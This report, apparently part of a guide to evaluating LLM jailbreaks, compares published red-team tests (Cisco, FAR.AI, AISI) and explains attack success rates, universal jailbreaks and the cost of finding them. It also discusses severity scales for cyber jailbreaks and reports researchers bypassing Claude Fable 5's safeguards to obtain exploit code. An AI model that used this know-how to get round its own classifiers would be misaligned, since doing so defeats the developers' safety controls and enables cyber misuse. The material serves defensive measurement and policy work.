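4. The threshold, if the judge gives grades, and the number of answers at each grade.
5. The TPR and FPR for each technique and target, with the number of human-labelled successes and failures behind each figure.

Publishers often have good reason to keep harmful responses private. They can still release the judge's error rates, so that readers can correct for its mistakes under the publisher's definition of success. Someone has to score the responses again to apply a different definition, such as counting only complete answers, so a publisher could give vetted researchers access to them.

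## Comparing published tests of different systems

Two testers who count attempts the same way and use equally accurate judges can still publish very different results if they attack different targets or attack them differently. For example, a company choosing a model would have trouble using Cisco's test of 15 closed models (May 2026) and FAR.AI's leaderboard (July 2026) together, because Cisco reports success rates, FAR.AI counts universal jailbreaks, and the two tests have no model in common.

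### A procedure for comparing two tests

A reader can start by filling in nine fields for each test, writing "not stated" where the publisher leaves one out. A difference in any of them can change the result:

1. Model version and date. Developers can change a model or its safeguards without changing the name. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, "GPT-5.6 Sol" refers to different versions in ChatGPT and in Codex, the company's coding tool, so a result for one may not hold for the other.
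2. Interface. An app may add its own filters and instructions, which can lower the rate. An API lets attackers automate their attempts, which can raise it.
3. System prompt. Strict instructions from an operator may make a model refuse more often. An attacker who can write the system prompt may get further, as with Skeleton Key on GPT-4.
4. Detectors. Switching them off usually raises the rate, sometimes from nearly zero to over 80%.
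5. Attack list. Well-known prompts may fail only because the developer has already blocked them. Prompts that testers chose because they had worked before push the rate up.
6. Turns allowed. An attacker with several turns can respond to a refusal instead of giving up.
7. Budget and skill. More attempts raise any best-of-*k* rate, and an expert may succeed where a random search fails.
8. Harm domain. Developers protect some domains more heavily than others. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gave five hours as the time needed to jailbreak a model for biological misuse, against ten minutes for other harmful content.
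9. Success threshold. A tester who requires an attack to work on 75% of requests will count fewer universal jailbreaks than one who requires 50%.

The next step is to work out whether each difference between the tests would raise or lower the attack success rate. Suppose a school tests one homework assistant with 50 well-known prompts and another with a week of expert attacks, and the attacks on the second succeed less often. The second is probably harder to jailbreak, because it did better against stronger attacks. If the attacks on the second succeeded more often, the school couldn't tell whether the cause was a weaker assistant or the stronger attacks.

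### How much detectors, settings and apps matter

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows how much detectors can change the result of a single attack. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak, almost the same as without it. With the safeguards on, it solved 10.0%, and after OpenAI added further mitigations, it solved 0%. Three reports could each publish a different one of these rates for the same jailbreak and model name, and all be correct. The 0% is weak evidence of how the system would handle a new attack, because OpenAI had used this one to improve its defences.

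A reader can't tell from the publisher's name whether the detectors were on. In the same document, OpenAI also reports a jailbreak test of the model without the classifiers that protect it in production. AISI had the developers' cyber classifiers switched off in one of its cybersecurity tests to measure the most the models could do. Such tests don't show how easily a customer could jailbreak the product.

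Settings can matter almost as much. Conley and Chang, who ran Cisco's test, tried Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on and off. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 88.30% of the time with reasoning off and 43.47% with it on. A customer can't tell which rate to expect from a report that gives only the model's name.

An app can add further layers to a model, such as a hidden system prompt or a filter. Unit 42's *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products* reports manual tests of 17 web apps, each using its default model, with findings current as of November 2024. The researchers expected the apps to have strong protection beyond the models' own training, but they found some way to jailbreak every one. They didn't run the same prompts on the underlying models, so the results can't show how much protection the apps added. An outsider also usually can't tell which layer stopped a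 failed attack. A low jailbreak rate for one app would therefore be weak evidence about another app built on the same model.

Unit 42's owner, Palo Alto Networks, sells products for controlling which AI apps employees use, and the article recommends them. This business interest may also help explain why the researchers tested apps instead of models, but it doesn't make the results wrong.

### Cisco's and FAR.AI's tests side by side

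*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) gives most of the details needed to fill in the nine fields for FAR.AI. The Cisco column has more gaps.

| Field | Cisco | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Version and date | 15 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast; published 27 May, test dates not stated | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 in the week of 13 July; Gemini 3.1 Pro and three older models in the week of 29 June |
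| Interface | Models available through an API | Developers' APIs, chat only |
| System prompt | No product's own | No product's own, though some attack components supply one |
| Detectors | No product filters; developers' built-in ones not stated | Whatever each developer runs behind its API |
| Attack list | 2,006 single prompts per model; five main multi-turn strategies | 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided combinations of 67 components |
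| Turns | One in the first test, several in the second | One message, sometimes with scripted follow-ups |
| Budget and skill | About 466 multi-turn attacks per model, which adapt to the answers | 1,500 fixed attacks per model; one experienced red-teamer designed the expert set |
| Harm domain | Broad, from profanity to murder | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber |
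| Success threshold | Each successful attack counts | At least 75% of the 72 requests in a domain |

The difference in the last row alone means that one result can't be converted into the other. For example, an attack that worked on 60% of requests would raise a success rate like Cisco's but add nothing to FAR.AI's count.

The two tests still agree on a rough division between developers. In Cisco's multi-turn test, every Claude and GPT model had a lower rate than Gemini 3 Pro and both versions of Grok. FAR.AI found the same division among newer models from the same developers. F5 Labs, the research team of the security vendor F5, uses a third scoring method. Its *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap. Security Is Not* gives Claude Fable 5 a security score of 98.01, where higher is better, and Grok 4.5 the lowest score on the board, 45.20. Because the three tests have so little in common,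 their agreement is fairly good evidence of a real difference between developers, but not of its size.

### How Cisco's ranking changed

The table shows how the order changed for nine of Conley and Chang's 15 models, listed from the highest single-turn rate to the lowest. The single-turn rates for the three Nova models are calculated from their multi-turn rates and the published differences.

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
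|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |

Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-highest rate of all 15 models on single prompts and the lowest over several turns. On single prompts, GPT-5.4 was level with the five Claude models, whose rates ranged from 2.19% to 3.64%. Over several turns, it did worse than all five.

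The attackers' extra turns probably don't fully explain why Gemini 3 Pro's rate quadrupled, because all three Nova models had much lower rates in the multi-turn test. An attacker who may send several messages can always stop after the first, so extra turns shouldn't lower the success rate if the requests and opening messages are the same. The two tests must therefore differ in something else too. The requests are a likely difference, because Conley and Chang list different kinds of content for the two tests, such as profanity and specialised advice for single prompts, and murder and prompt extraction for conversations.

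The change in ranking is still informative because every model went through the same two tests, but small gaps between models are not. Six models had multi-turn rates between 11.16% and 13.53%, and with about 466 attacks per model, the margin of error on each rate is roughly 3 percentage points. The true margin is probably wider, because each conversation contained about five attacks, and attacks in the same conversation are likely to succeed or fail together.

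Cisco also sells protection for AI systems, which gives it an interest in high attack success rates, and its researchers deliberately included prompts with high success rates in the test. Conley and Chang disclose this and warn against treating the results as estimates of how often attacks succeed in the real world. The selection probably raised the rates overall, but it's hard to see how Cisco would benefit from moving Nova 2 Lite from near the top to the bottom.

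### What FAR.AI's totals depend on

FAR.AI's totals of universal jailbreaks combine two very different searches:

| Model | From 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-guided attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | 448 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | 249 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The totals depend on the mix of random and expert-guided attacks. At these rates, 1,500 random attacks would have produced about 95 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, and 1,500 expert-guided attacks would have produced about 1,155. The percentages are therefore more useful than the totals, and are best compared separately for each search. Grok 4.5 looks three and a half times as vulnerable as Gemini 3.1 Pro in the random search, but less than twice as vulnerable in the expert-guided search.

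FAR.AI tested attacks in three rounds because running every attack on every request would have cost too much. An attack first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on half of another 24, and finally on 75% of all 72. This seems reasonable, since an attack that worked on 75% of requests would pass the first round about 97% of the time if the judge made no mistakes.

The judge's mistakes make the final threshold stricter than it looks. In a check against human labels, it missed 23.6% of real successes and wrongly flagged 2.3% of failures as successes. At those error rates, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to average a recorded success rate of 75%. In biology the judge missed a third of real successes, so even an attack that always worked would average only 67%. This may be one reason FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in biology on any of the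 four models. The threshold was still reachable, because the older Grok 4.3 had ten in that domain. The judge may miss fewer successes when an attack is strong and the answers are clearer.

Timm and colleagues argue that the judge's errors don't affect the comparison between models. They have good evidence of this for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, where the judge missed successes at similar rates, but none for the Claude and GPT models, because the 200 answers they checked from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 contained no real successes for the judge to miss. Even so, missed successes are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 448 to zero.

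### What zero successes prove

When a large random search finds no universal jailbreaks, a reader can calculate an upper bound on how common they are among attacks of that kind. Let *p* be the share of attacks, drawn the way FAR.AI drew its random ones, that would count as universal jailbreaks on a model. The chance that all 1,000 fail is (1 − *p*)^1000. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so 0.3% is the upper bound at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives approximately the same bound.

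| True share of random attacks that work | Chance that all 1,000 fail |
|---|---|
| 1.8%, the rate on Gemini 3.1 Pro | About 1 in 80 million |
| 0.3% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 90% |
| 0.005% | 95% |

The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore rule out a weakness to this search comparable to Gemini's. They provide little evidence about which of the last two rows applies, although a model in the third row has twice as many working attacks as one in the fourth. FAR.AI's components can form more than 100 million valid combinations, so if 0.3% of them worked, there would be more than 300,000 working attacks, and an attacker needs only one.

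Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, turns this reasoning into a way to plan tests. Kaur compares the chance of a clean result on a risky system with the chance of one on an acceptably safe system:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − risky rate) ÷ (1 − safe rate)]^*n*

where *n* is the number of independent trials. A ratio near 1 means that the clean result is almost worthless as evidence, and a ratio near 0 means that it strongly favours the safe system. If the risky rate is 1% and the safe rate is half that, 458 clean trials shift the odds tenfold towards safety. If the risky rate is 0.1%, 520 clean trials give a ratio of 0.77, which should hardly change anyone's mind. For harms rarer than about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 clean trials can't shift the odds by a factor of two.

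Kaur accepts that clean results can be useful. When the risky rate is 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single observed failure, because a risky system would probably have failed several times. Kaur criticizes developers for rarely working out in advance which claims a test is large enough to support.

The 0.3% bound doesn't apply to a skilled attacker, who doesn't choose attacks at random. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, FAR.AI found that 1.8% of the random attacks worked, compared with 46% of those that the expert designed from the same components. It would be misleading to divide 3 by the 500 failed expert-guided attacks and report a 0.6% bound for Fable and Sol. The 500 were one person's choices, not a random sample, so the bound wouldn't apply to a different expert. FAR.AI also left out "dynamic" attacks, in which the attacker keeps changing a prompt in response to the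 target's answers. Timm and colleagues note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust targets.

Kaur argues that a test's value depends on how differently it turns out on weak and strong systems. Suppose an expert campaign breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones. If it fails once, that is as much evidence of strength as about 4,400 clean prompts at the 0.1% rate above. If a campaign instead breaks 90% of weak systems and 85% of strong ones, even five failures provide less evidence than one failure of the first campaign. By this standard, FAR.AI's random search is good at separating Grok and Gemini from the other two and poor at separating Fable from Sol.

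### Whether two results for GPT-5.6 Sol conflict

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI found at least one in every round of its testing. The fullest account of AISI's work is in OpenAI's system card, published on 9 July 2026. AISI's blog lists no separate post about the work, so readers have only OpenAI's description. That description is easier to believe because it is unflattering to OpenAI.

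OpenAI reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber attacks, including some that kept working throughout long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing exploits for them. The testers often needed only hours to find a jailbreak, and the jailbreaks didn't seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one before launch, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

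| | FAR.AI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as universal | Works on at least 75% of 72 requests in one domain | No percentage stated |
| Attacker | 1,500 prepared attacks that don't adapt | Testers who worked over several rounds |
| Information | What an API customer can see | The safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of its policy and live classifier results |
| Target | The model in the week of 13 July | Versions that OpenAI was still improving before launch |
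| Harm domain | Five domains, in chat | Cyber attacks, including long tasks by agents |
| Result | None found | At least one in every round |

Davies gives AISI's general definition of a universal jailbreak as a reusable recipe for carrying out harmful processes that need many interactions with the model. An attack could meet FAR.AI's threshold on separate questions but fail halfway through a long hacking task. A recipe that suited agents but not chat could meet AISI's definition but miss FAR.AI's threshold.

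FAR.AI showed that none of its prepared attacks met its threshold, and AISI showed that testers with inside information could build attacks that worked. Both results could be true even if the two teams tested the same version of the model. They would conflict only if FAR.AI claimed that no universal jailbreak existed, which Timm and colleagues expressly avoid claiming.

FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak in the previous model, GPT-5.5, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI found one after six hours of expert work. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that experts may find a jailbreak even when fixed attacks find none.

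FAR.AI's result is more relevant to readers worried about attackers who copy and combine public techniques, and AISI's to those worried about well-resourced groups. However, AISI's result probably understates the time an outsider would need, because real attackers can't see how the classifiers respond.

### Cost and time as alternatives to a success rate

Davies reported in 2025 that testers had jailbroken every leading model they tried. When every system fails, testers can still rank them by how long it takes to find a first universal jailbreak. For some models, that time rose from ten minutes to seven hours in six months, an improvement that a yes-or-no result would not have shown.

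FAR.AI compares systems by the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak through random search, which it puts at $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Cost has an advantage over attack success rate (ASR) because it reflects both how rarely attacks work and how much effort it takes to find one that does. It also helps show whether a poorly funded attacker could get through, which governments care about.

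The dollar figures depend heavily on how they are calculated. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's own summary, gives $24 as the cost of finding a universal cyber jailbreak on Grok 4.5. Timm and colleagues also give $206 for the same model and domain. The lower figure is apparently FAR.AI's total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. The higher one estimates what a single attacker would pay to find one jailbreak and confirm that it works reliably, adjusted for near-duplicates. The choice of method also changes which domain looks weakest. Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain to jailbreak by the first method, but by the second it is the most expensive of the domains in which FAR.AI found a universal jailbreak.

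The estimated cost also depends on the attacker's method. Finding a cyber jailbreak on Gemini 3.1 Pro would cost an estimated $581 if the attacker first screened each candidate on eight requests, but about $6,200 if they ran the full test on every candidate. Timm and colleagues varied these assumptions and found that the ranking of the models stayed the same, so the ranking is much more reliable than the dollar estimates.

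For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI gives only a lower limit of about $14,200 on the cost of finding a jailbreak. It gives the same limit for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it also found no jailbreak. The limit therefore mostly reflects the size of the search and can't show which of these systems is hardest to break. FAR.AI's headline claim that costs differ more than a hundredfold holds for Grok, where the limit is about 245 times the average cost. For Gemini, the limit is only about 51 times the average cost.

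The dollar cost of finding a jailbreak also depends on the model's API prices. If a developer halved its prices, its model would cost half as much to jailbreak with the same safeguards. Counting the attacks needed to find a jailbreak avoids this problem. FAR.AI's random search found one universal jailbreak for about every 16 attacks on Grok 4.5 and every 56 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

FAR.AI's costs and AISI's times do not apply to every attacker. FAR.AI's costs exclude the labour of building its tools, which it assumes the attacker already has. AISI's times depend on a few experts, who may be lucky or unlucky and sometimes have information that outsiders lack. Both measures also cover only the first discovery of a jailbreak. Once someone shares a universal jailbreak, others can use it almost for free until the developer blocks it.

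For well-defended systems, the cost or time needed for a successful jailbreak is a better basis for comparison than attack success rate (ASR), if the testers used the same methods on each system. ASR is more useful for checking whether an update has weakened a model's defences against a fixed set of attacks. A tester who publishes a cost or time should also report the number of attempts, the hours of skilled work, the tools, and any inside information the attackers had.

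## Rating how serious a jailbreak is

A jailbreak's technique label and success rate describe how it works and how often it succeeds, but not what an attacker gains from it. Suppose two jailbreaks both use Base64, and so have the same label. One makes the school's homework assistant reveal a quiz answer nine times in ten, and the other makes it change a pupil's marks one time in a hundred. The school should deal with the changed marks first, even though that jailbreak has a much lower success rate.

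Developers sometimes cite differences in severity when responding to jailbreak results for their own models. WIRED quotes Rohin Shah, director of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, as saying that one set of published results was not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety because not all jailbreaks are equally severe. Jailbreaks do differ in severity, but this only helps Google's case if the ones in question were minor, and nobody can show that without a way to rate them.

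*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) recommends rating each exchange with two separate scores, one for what the user asked for and one for what the model gave back. The two scores distinguish a vague answer to a dangerous request from a detailed answer to a minor one. They don't show how many other people could get the same answer, or whether those people could have got it elsewhere.

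### Whether a technique can have a severity

Since June 2024, Microsoft has held that a jailbreak's severity depends on its consequences, not on the technique. Kumari gives unauthorised access and automated actions as examples of such consequences.

Rating a jailbreak by its consequences works well for someone investigating an incident in one system. It is less useful to a developer who has just received a report of a new jailbreak, because there may be no incident yet. The developer also can't see every product that other companies have built on its model. If it waited for consequences before deciding how urgent the report was, it would respond only after someone had been hurt.

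Developers have to choose which jailbreaks to fix first, because they can't fix them all and new ones will keep appearing. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof NIST's Apostol Vassilev published in June 2026, showing that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

The bug-bounty programme 0DIN does rate techniques. The formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a score from 0 to 10:

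score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.30 × subjects + 0.30 × fidelity)

The first three terms are the shares of vendors, models and test subjects on which the technique works, and the last is the average fidelity of the answers. A technique that affects 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with 80% fidelity, scores 6.95. Vendors count for more than models because defeating several companies' safeguards is a wider problem than defeating several models from the same company.

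0DIN's score is useful for sorting submissions, but no term in it measures whether the answers gave attackers anything new. A technique that got every model to repeat text from a library book could in principle score as high as one that got every model to write new malware. Microsoft's approach takes full account of the harm but can't rate a technique before anyone has used it. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum have tried to rate techniques in advance by what those techniques would give attackers in general.

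### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic proposed its scale after a dispute in which there was no such scale to use. According to Resilient Cyber, Amazon researchers had reportedly bypassed Claude Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. On 12 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and another Anthropic model, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access worldwide. On 30 June it announced that Fable would return.

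According to Resilient Cyber, the government worried that a leading model would be a national security risk in the wrong hands if people could jailbreak it into producing offensive cyber capabilities. Anthropic replied that the finding was a borderline case involving routine defensive work. In its tests, weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the same demonstrations.

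If those tests were sound, the demonstration gave attackers very little, but the tests don't show whether the technique was minor. A method that gets a model past its safeguards on an easy task may also work on a hard one, and Haiku's ability to do the easy task is no evidence about what else Fable would have done. Anthropic's reply addressed what the researchers had got Fable to do, but the government had reason to care about what else the technique could make it do.

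Anthropic has since published a list of the cyber tasks that Fable's classifiers should block, which suggests another reason for the disagreement. Anthropic considers finding vulnerabilities "low-risk dual use" if other models can already find them, and it would like to allow much of this work. It considers writing exploits "high-risk dual use" and wants to block this work until it can limit access to trusted users. If the same policy applied in June, both sides could have been describing the finding accurately, because the exploit code would have been a failure of the safeguards even if it gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models.

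Before Fable returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, verified this. The figure shows that Anthropic had fixed this particular vulnerability, but it doesn't measure how serious the vulnerability had been.

AI Frontiers called the finding an "alleged narrow cyber jailbreak", but still considers limited jailbreaks dangerous when they target high-risk domains. Under that view, a rating needs separate scores for how broad a jailbreak is and how much harm it could do.

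### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity draft

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported the publication of Anthropic's draft scale on 4 July. Anthropic drew it up with its partners in Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Anthropic's strongest models for defensive work. The partners included Amazon, whose researchers had reported the bypass, and Microsoft, which had argued that techniques have no severity.

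The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels. The lowest, CJS-0, is for "informational" findings. The levels above it run from low (CJS-1) to critical (CJS-4), with medium and high in between. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, such as vulnerability scanners and public exploit collections.
- Breadth is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on.
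- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

Because capability gain concerns expertise in hacking and ease of weaponization concerns expertise in using language models, a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. For example, it might produce work that impresses professional hackers but need an expert prompter throughout.

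A jailbreak gets the top score for capability gain, 4, if it produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, and if misuse would have severe consequences. Unreliable output lowers the score. If a model lists a hundred supposed flaws and only three are real, the attacker still needs an expert to find the three.

Success rates count toward ease of weaponization. In the earlier outline that Resilient Cyber quotes, a jailbreak scores high if it works on the first or second try and low if it needs skilled prompting and many retries. A high attack success rate can therefore raise the rating, but it is only part of one of the four axes.

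Reviewers add the four scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: the jailbreak produced one output that is dangerous enough by itself to justify a higher level, developers can't quickly fix the weakness, or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other unfixed findings.

A zero for capability gain ends the scoring. The finding is then CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is.

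Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, so averaging the levels is misleading. One CJS-1 and one CJS-3 finding have an average level of 2, as do two CJS-2 findings. But if each step tripled the seriousness (Anthropic doesn't give a number), the first pair would total 1 + 9, or 10 units, and the second 3 + 3, or 6.

The security researcher Chema Alonso welcomed the draft in *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")*, published on El lado del mal. He points out that many jailbreak papers measure impact only with benchmark prompts and lists of blocked categories, and he expects the scale to make the real impact of jailbreaks easier to understand.

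### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which is meant to work across developers. Tom's Hardware calls the two documents strikingly similar. Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, but Tom's Hardware had no confirmation that the company helped write the framework.

The Forum uses four factors similar to Anthropic's and scores each from 0 to 3. It groups capability gain and capability scope under severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery under likelihood. The table shows both ends of each factor's scale, as Tom's Hardware describes them.

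| Factor | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models or tools | Abilities similar to those of a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target, and attackers can't adapt it | Works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of cyber task |
| Ease of deployment | Needs a skilled person to steer it | A novice can use it to automate an attack with little effort |
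| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The scores for severity and likelihood add up to a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain has extra influence because it sets both a minimum and a maximum for the rest. In Anthropic's draft, it determines the rating by itself only when it is zero.

The Forum also describes a zero rating differently. Anthropic calls CJS-0 "informational", which could suggest that nobody needs to act. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak rated zero isn't necessarily harmless, and that developers should handle it under their usual policies and ordinary cybersecurity ratings.

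The definition of the highest capability-gain score has changed too. Anthropic compares the output with the work of human experts, while the Forum compares the jailbroken model with an unguarded one. The Forum's comparison is easier to test because a developer can run its own model without safeguards, as OpenAI did when it tested a jailbreak on CyberGym. But a jailbreak of a weak model could fully meet the Forum's description of a 3 without enabling anything that free tools can't do. It would then also fit the description of a 0, which presumably takes precedence.

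A jailbreak needs to unlock only two unrelated kinds of task to get the full score of 3 for scope. One that unlocks twenty would get the same score, so the factor can't distinguish fairly broad jailbreaks from universal ones.

### Two findings on both scales

Two hypothetical findings show how the rules work. The first, "the public trick", is an encoding method that anyone can look up. It unlocks several unrelated kinds of cyber task, and a novice can automate it, but free tools already do each task equally well. In the second, "the hidden flaw", a specialist with a privileged account spends months steering a model until it finds a critical, previously unknown flaw in one widely used program. No other tool could have found the flaw, and the technique works on nothing else.

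The scores below are inferences from the published descriptions.

| Factor | Public trick, Anthropic | Public trick, Forum | Hidden flaw, Anthropic | Hidden flaw, Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Breadth or scope | Not scored | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ease of weaponization or deployment | Not scored | 3 | Lowest | 0 |
| Discoverability or ease of discovery | Not scored | 3 | 0 | 0 |
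| Effect on the rating | CJS-0 | Zero gain holds it down | Reviewers can raise the provisional level | High gain holds it up |

Simply adding the Forum's scores would give the public trick 9 points out of 12 and the hidden flaw 3. That order is wrong, because the public trick gives attackers nothing they lack, while the hidden flaw gives them a way into a program that many people use. Both frameworks have a rule to prevent this mistake. The Forum builds the correction into the rating, while Anthropic leaves it to reviewers, who would have good grounds to raise the level because a hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely deployed software is one of Anthropic's examples.

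A small change in capability gain also affects the two scales' ratings differently. Suppose a reviewer decides that the public trick saves attackers a little time and gives it a 1 for capability gain. Under Anthropic's rules, the other three scores then count, and because they are all high, the finding could rise from CJS-0 to a much higher rating. The Forum's ceiling should still keep the rating low.

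### When freely available tools improve

Both frameworks measure capability gain against what attackers can already get at the time, so a jailbreak's rating can change even if the jailbreak doesn't. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw publicly disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before its disclosure would have given attackers a large capability gain, but one that does so today is rated CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

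The same would happen with the hidden flaw. If a free model could find it a year later, the jailbreak's capability gain would score 0 under both frameworks. The jailbroken model's developer could reasonably stop treating the jailbreak as urgent, but people who use the affected program would be in more danger than before, because anyone with the free model could now find the flaw. A falling jailbreak rating therefore doesn't show that the underlying problem has become less serious.

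Open-weight models already answer many requests that closed models refuse. Oathout and colleagues ran 1,849 cyber misuse prompts and found that the leading open-weight model gave a violating answer to 44% of them. Every closed frontier model did so for less than 16%, and two did so for less than 1%. These rates measure how often the models answer, but provide little information about the quality of the answers. A jailbreak that makes a closed model answer as often as an open-weight one still provides a capability gain if the closed model does the task better.

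A jailbreak may also matter if the closed model lets an attacker do the same task with less effort. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that, under Anthropic's draft, a technique can count as severe if it greatly reduces the expertise, time or resources an attacker needs. This matters for the June dispute because showing that Haiku could eventually reproduce a demonstration would not show that it was as quick or easy to use as Fable.

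A jailbreak's discoverability score can rise over time, even as better free models lower its capability gain. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, credits an automated search method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking with starting an era of easier jailbreak discovery. With better search tools, a technique that once took specialists months to find could take hours. Because both discoverability and capability gain can change, a rating is hard to interpret without a date.

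The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) notes that a fixed baseline is clear and consistent but could hold back careful developers if others release models with weaker safeguards. A moving baseline avoids that problem but may allow "risk creep", a gradual rise in risk. For example, if three developers each relaxed their safeguards a little, each could truthfully say that a jailbreak of its model added nothing to what the other two offered. The Forum called the choice an open question in 2025, but its new framework uses a moving baseline and is therefore exposed to risk creep.

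### Who assigns the rating

Anthropic reviews the cyber jailbreaks that outsiders report in Fable, so the company whose safeguards failed also decides how serious the failure was. Resilient Cyber compares this to the software vendors that maintain their own vulnerability scores, and expects the same doubts about credibility. Anthropic's rule against lowering a provisional level offers some protection, but not against a low initial score. The most important low score is a zero for capability gain, which Anthropic argued for in June.

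The Forum's framework answers only part of this criticism. A shared scale is harder for any one developer to skew, but the Forum's members are the developers themselves. Resilient Cyber favors moving the work to a body with wider membership, such as OWASP, which is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). The author discloses being a founding member of that project. Its other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, as well as NIST and the US National Security Agency, so the move would reduce the developers' influence but not remove it.

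Resilient Cyber also objects that the scale ignores where a model is running. Jailbreaking a customer-service chatbot is very different from using the same jailbreak on an agent that controls a company's servers. Microsoft made this argument in 2024, and it is correct, but a developer can't account for every customer's system in one score. It is more practical for the developer to rate the technique and for each customer to adjust the rating for its own system. Resilient Cyber doubts that most customers will do this, because most never adjusted the scores for ordinary software flaws.

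Those scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10 and was a model for both jailbreak scales. Resilient Cyber reports that one study found choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random, and that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing its deadlines for federal agencies on CVSS. One weakness of CVSS severity scores is that they don't measure whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. The jailbreak scales share that weakness, since ease of discovery measures only whether attackers could obtain a technique. Developers should therefore consider evidence of real use separately when deciding what to fix first, even though that evidence is patchy.

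Both scales cover only cyber misuse. That is an understandable place to start, because every member of the Frontier Model Forum has named advanced cyber threats as a key risk in its own safety framework, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). But a jailbreak that got help with a biological weapon would have no rating on either scale, and the missing rating wouldn't mean that its severity was low.

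Every score also depends on the rater's judgement about which existing tools are comparable, how much skill a novice has, and whether two cyber tasks are unrelated. If two raters differed by one point in the same direction on each of the Forum's four factors, their totals would be four points apart on a range of 12. Neither scale appears to have public figures on agreement between raters, and the Forum still plans to test version 1.0 on different jailbreaks. Its consultation is open until 21 December 2026.

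The Forum could use those tests to measure agreement between raters, by having people inside and outside the affected companies score the same findings separately. It should report agreement for each factor, because a disagreement between 0 and 1 on capability gain can determine whether a finding gets a meaningful rating, while the same disagreement on ease of discovery changes the total by only one point.
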